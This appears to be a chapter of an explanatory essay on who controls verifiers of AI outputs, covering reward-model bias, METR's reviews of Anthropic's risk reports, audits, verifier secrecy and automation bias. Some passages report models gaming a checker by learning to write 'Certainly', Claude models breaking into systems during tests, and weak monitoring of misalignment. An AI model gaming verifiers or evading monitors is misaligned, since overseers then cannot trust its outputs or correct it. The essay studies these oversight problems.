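| Strict | 80% | 5% | 720 | 5 | 275 |

With the lenient threshold, the seller can advertise that doctors no longer have to read 88% of letters, while patients bear the consequences of 25 more wrong ones. A hospital might well prefer the strict threshold, but it can choose it only if it controls the setting and knows both error rates. The seller could also replace the model behind the verifier overnight. The hospital's audit would then cover a verifier no longer in use, and doctors would see no difference on their screens.

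### Whose preferences a reward model carries

A reward model gets its standard from its labels, so the choice of labellers matters as much as the wording of a rubric. Selecting outputs by score can also turn a narrow majority preference into a uniform result. If 60% of labellers prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, the reward model should score the blunt reply slightly higher, and a system that always submits the higher-scoring reply will choose the blunt one every time.

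The group of labellers can be small. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the preferences of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The company wrote the contractors' instructions and selected the contractors partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. Even so, they agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

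A reward model can get its values from the pretrained model it is built on, as well as from labellers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models by how they scored words that psychologists associate with different values. Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, meaning warmth and close relationships. The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models from both on the same preference data with the same process.

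Scores for single words are a limited measure of values, and the difference may be smaller for full replies. But the result suggests that a company can choose its labellers carefully and still get a reward model with values it didn't intend, because the reward model is built on a language model that another company trained.

### Four arrangements compared

A developer can check its own product, as Anthropic does with auto mode. It can also let customers write the rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model released in October 2025, classifies text according to a policy the customer writes, and customers can download the model and run it themselves. Anyone can rerun a public checker such as Lean. Finally, an outside evaluator can examine the developer, as METR has done at Anthropic.

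| | Developer: auto mode | Customer: gpt-oss-safeguard | Public checker: Lean | Outside evaluator: METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference or rubric | Anthropic, with rules added by customers | The customer | Whoever writes the formal statement | METR, partly using Anthropic's own thresholds |
| Training labels | Anthropic | OpenAI | None needed | None needed |
| Threshold | Anthropic | The customer, through the policy's wording | None, since a proof passes or fails | METR's judgement |
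| Unannounced changes | Anthropic | Only the customer, after downloading the model | Hard to hide, since the code is public | METR can change its methods, and Anthropic the access it gives |
| Rerunning the check | Anthropic, and users only through the product | The customer | Anyone | Only people with the same access |
| Appeals | The user, if Claude can ask | The customer | Lean's developers, in public | METR, after comments from Anthropic |

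Customers usually know best what they need, and a hospital that sets its own threshold for accepting outputs also bears the consequences of its mistakes. However, few customers have the data to build a good verifier. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from a written policy. A customer's interests may also conflict with other people's. An advertising agency that writes its own policy on misleading claims has a reason to make it lax, and the people who see the adverts have no say in the policy.

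With a public checker, it matters much less who ran the check. A mathematician who distrusts OpenAI can run its proofs through several independent Lean kernels. Whoever writes the formal statement still has a lot of control, because the checker tests a proof only against the statement as written. But the statement is public too, so other people can read it and object.

### What a developer can see, and what it misses

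A developer that checks its own product has all the data and can act on it the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that an outsider could not easily have done. After Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases. A quick scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those.

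The same episode shows how a self-check can fail. Anthropic's original search, which relied on an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts only in August, while collecting material to share with METR and before METR had started reading.

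The larger search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents make a small test. A search with an independent 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. In addition, Claude reviewed the behaviour of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

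ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) picks out another example. Anthropic had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, and it revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk after finding out. Both cases are public because Anthropic disclosed them, which counts in its favour. But a company can disclose only the failures it finds, and it has less reason to look hard for those that would delay a product.

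Outsiders make mistakes too. All four break-ins happened in tests that one outside partner built, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

### METR at Anthropic

METR carried out several assessments at Anthropic in autumn 2026, on quite different terms. In September, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk. In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

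| Published | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mostly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, plus ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| 20 October | Only the internal version of the risk report | Could redact it or veto publication, but did neither |
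| 5 November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say that it had done so |

In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would have been too optimistic, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access.

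The November review reached a similar verdict on a different risk, that AI systems will speed up AI research dangerously. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and an outside evaluator who applies a company's own threshold controls only part of the verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two such thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

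A reviewer with wider access may also be unable to publish some of what it sees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were redacted. But readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to the conclusions, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

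Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's judgement is not independent enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed giving evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would treat some of these ties as conflicts of interest.

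The point about authority is hard to answer because METR can publish a criticism but can't order Anthropic to stop using a model. The claim that METR isn't independent is less convincing, given how critical its reviews have been. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but allowed its publication without redactions. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. For example, the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR wrote this version of the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make in response. METR also did the September assessment unpaid, so it had no fee to lose. These examples don't show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic had to withdraw a profitable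 product.

The terms for outside evaluators have improved since Gyges wrote. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, but according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), it cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

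### Audits by agreement and by law

Other AI companies are about to hire outside auditors too. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House, and on 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company has until 31 December to set up its own safety team and appoint an outside auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it has complied.

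Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work. Because the companies hire the auditors, an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. METR avoided this conflict in its unpaid work.

Illinois has gone further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law signed in July makes Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. This answers part of Gyges's objection, because a company can't cancel a legally required audit when it dislikes the results.

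All of these audits examine companies and models, not individual outputs. An auditor might confirm that Anthropic measured auto mode's error rates properly and hasn't weakened the classifier since. That would be useful, but a programmer still couldn't tell from it whether a command auto mode had just allowed was safe.

### Should a verifier be secret?

Publishing a verifier lets other people find its faults. SWE-bench's tests, the patches and the code that reads the results were all available, so Yu and colleagues could identify hundreds of wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. People outside Anthropic couldn't do the same for auto mode's classifier, because they can't see the verdicts it gives other users.

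Publication also makes some verifiers easier to game, especially those that leave a lot unchecked. Anyone who has seen the twenty pairs of dates in the opening example can write a program that passes by storing the twenty answers, even if it can't count days. Making a proof checker public adds almost no risk, because knowing the rules of logic doesn't help anyone prove a false theorem, though knowing about a bug in the checker's kernel does. Test suites and LLM judges fall between these two cases.

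Keeping a verifier secret does little to protect it from a model that trains against it, because every verdict reveals something about how the verifier judges. The models that learned to write "Certainly" never saw the checker's code. They found the error from rewards alone, over many thousands of attempts. Secrecy works better against outsiders, but only if the operator limits them to a few attempts.

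Even honest repeated submissions can distort a public leaderboard. Suppose a system solves 60% of tasks like those in a benchmark of 500. Its measured score will typically be about 2.2 points too high or too low. A developer who enters twenty equally good versions with independent results and reports the best score can expect it to be about 4 points too high.

A developer can get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing the method and error rates, keeping the test questions private, and letting an auditor see everything. It can also publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the verifier's files that changes if anyone alters them. The auditor can then confirm that the verifier in use is the one the developer measured, without making its contents public. For a learned verifier, the hash must cover the prompt, the threshold and the model's parameters,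 because a change in any of them can change the verdicts.

### Separating roles and allowing appeals

Two proposals from 2026 would divide control of verifiers among different people. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) would separate the people who produce evidence about an AI system from those who verify that evidence and those who decide what to do. Engineers would produce logs and test results, a separate group such as internal auditors would check them, and a board or committee would set the standard of evidence and settle disputes. The model is financial auditing, where the people who prepare the accounts don't sign them off.

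Srivastava and Sah write that "self-attested evidence is not verifiable evidence." In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the system at random so that it could compare results with and without it, and recorded every case in which a doctor overruled it. The other has only the accuracy figure. The system may work equally well in both hospitals, but only the first can show an outsider why it should keep using it.

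They also treat evidence as expiring. In a simple illustration, if confidence in a decision starts at 95%, falls by 5% of its current value each month and has to stay above 80%, the evidence needs renewing after a little over three months. Real evidence doesn't age this smoothly, and a new model can make an audit obsolete in a day. But the calculation suggests that an annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require, may be too infrequent for a product that changes every few months.

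The proposal doesn't deal with people who manipulate the evidence, a large gap that it acknowledges. Its verifiers are also departments of the same company, so everyone in the process may lose money if a product fails its review. Nobody has yet tested whether companies that divide the work this way make better decisions.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) divides the verifier into two parts. The hard part confirms facts that hardware can record, such as which model ran, how much computing power it used and whether it stayed inside its sandbox. The soft part decides questions of meaning, above all whether the system did any harm. Because hardware cannot determine this, a finding of harm would start as a claim and count only if it survived a fixed period in which people could challenge it, with an appeal to a slower and more trustworthy process.

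The company that runs an AI agent puts up a bond in advance and loses it if a finding of harm stands. The bond then goes to people who had objected to the agent and were harmed by it. The people affected also decide whether the agent may run, by paying into a fund for or against it. The formula adds up the square roots of each side's payments and squares the total, so a given sum counts for more when more people contribute to it. Five supporters who pay 4 each outweigh a single opponent who pays 36, by 100 to 36.

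The chips that run the agent would require a digitally signed licence. Chandra and colleagues note that whoever holds the signing key therefore has the real authority, regardless of the formula. They also limit the scheme to agents whose harm is reversible and fairly easy to establish, such as one that allocates a city's electricity. It suits content moderation less well, because people would disagree about whether harm had occurred.

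The distinction between hard and soft verdicts is useful even without the bond and the licence. A company could let users appeal an LLM judge's opinion that an answer is misleading, but not the result of a program's tests. Appeals mostly correct false rejections, though, because users rarely notice false acceptances. To find those, the company would need to check a random sample of accepted outputs.

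### How people treat a machine's approval

Some companies have a person make the final decision, and the verifier only advises. This works only if the person sometimes disagrees with the verifier.

Doctors often follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans and showed them suggested grades, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded correctly only 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%.

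If reviewers of AI outputs behaved like these radiologists, they would add much less protection than most people expect. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 100 outputs and sends them to a person for final approval. A reviewer who catches 20% of them would let 80 through, and one who catches 45% would let through 55. The radiologists also had years of training in the exact task, which many reviewers of AI outputs lack.

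In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge an AI system's recommendations, using reviews and law school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. A verifier that writes a fluent argument for a wrong verdict may therefore do more harm than one that gives only a score.

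Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think first by having them commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's, wait for the machine's answer, or ask for it. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. A company that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction will therefore probably choose a less effective one.

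People can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the program do better. A verifier's owner can't assume that users will learn from experience how much to trust it, especially if they see only its most obvious errors.

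Some UK business leaders use one AI system to check the facts in another's answers, although they know that such systems make mistakes (Woollacott, 2026). Woollacott's November article, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, covers a survey by the research company GWI in which 81% of leaders used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had at some point relied on AI for a major decision and later found that it had misled them. Leaders reported delayed decisions (36%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%).

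The 56% figure counts leaders who have made at least one such decision, not the share of decisions that went wrong, so it sounds worse than it is. A similar question about advice from colleagues might well get a similar answer. It also makes some sense to check one AI system with another, because the second model will catch some errors. Mistakes that both models share make this check less protective than a manager might think, and it helps more if the second model has to look up the original documents.

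Other surveys have mixed results. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* reports that 70% of 200 senior UK executives second-guess their own judgement when AI disagrees with them. Brightmine's *AI mistrust costing businesses £29bn* describes a survey in which almost all respondents spent some time each week checking AI outputs, 20% redid some or all of a task by hand, and 18% ignored the output entirely. Technology companies published both surveys, and people's descriptions of their own habits are less reliable than experiments. The two results are compatible, because an executive may defer to AI on strategy while employees redo its spreadsheets.

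### Facts that would justify trust

Suppose an insurance company's verifier has approved an AI-written summary of a customer's policy, and the customer wants to know whether to rely on it. The company's good name isn't enough. The customer, or someone acting for them, would need to know:

- how often the generator is right about policies like this one, and the verifier's τ and f on its current outputs
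- what the verifier checked, since a summary can match the policy on every point and still leave out the exclusion that matters
- whether the verifier is the same version that somebody measured
- whether the generator trained against this verifier, and how many drafts it rejected before this one
- who measured the error rates, what they stood to gain, and whether anyone else can repeat the measurement.

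Few companies publish all of this. How much the missing information matters depends on the task. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct summaries, but the company won't disclose f, the share of incorrect summaries it accepts, which could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. If the generator is right 80% of the time, between 95% and 99.7% of accepted summaries are correct, so the customer loses little by not knowing f. If the policy is so unusual that the generator is right only 10% of the time, the range is from 33% to 91%. The customer then can't tell whether an accepted summary is probably correct, and should ask for the measurement or have a person read the policy.

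An independent check can make up for missing information about a verifier. An insurance customer who can run a second, unrelated verifier or look up the relevant policy clause has less need to know how the insurer's verifier works. To trust a formal proof, it is nearly enough to rerun the checker and read the statement being proved. Rerunning a verifier can't settle a judgement about meaning or harm, so trust also requires recent error rates from someone the verifier's owner doesn't control, and a person with the authority to overturn the verdict.
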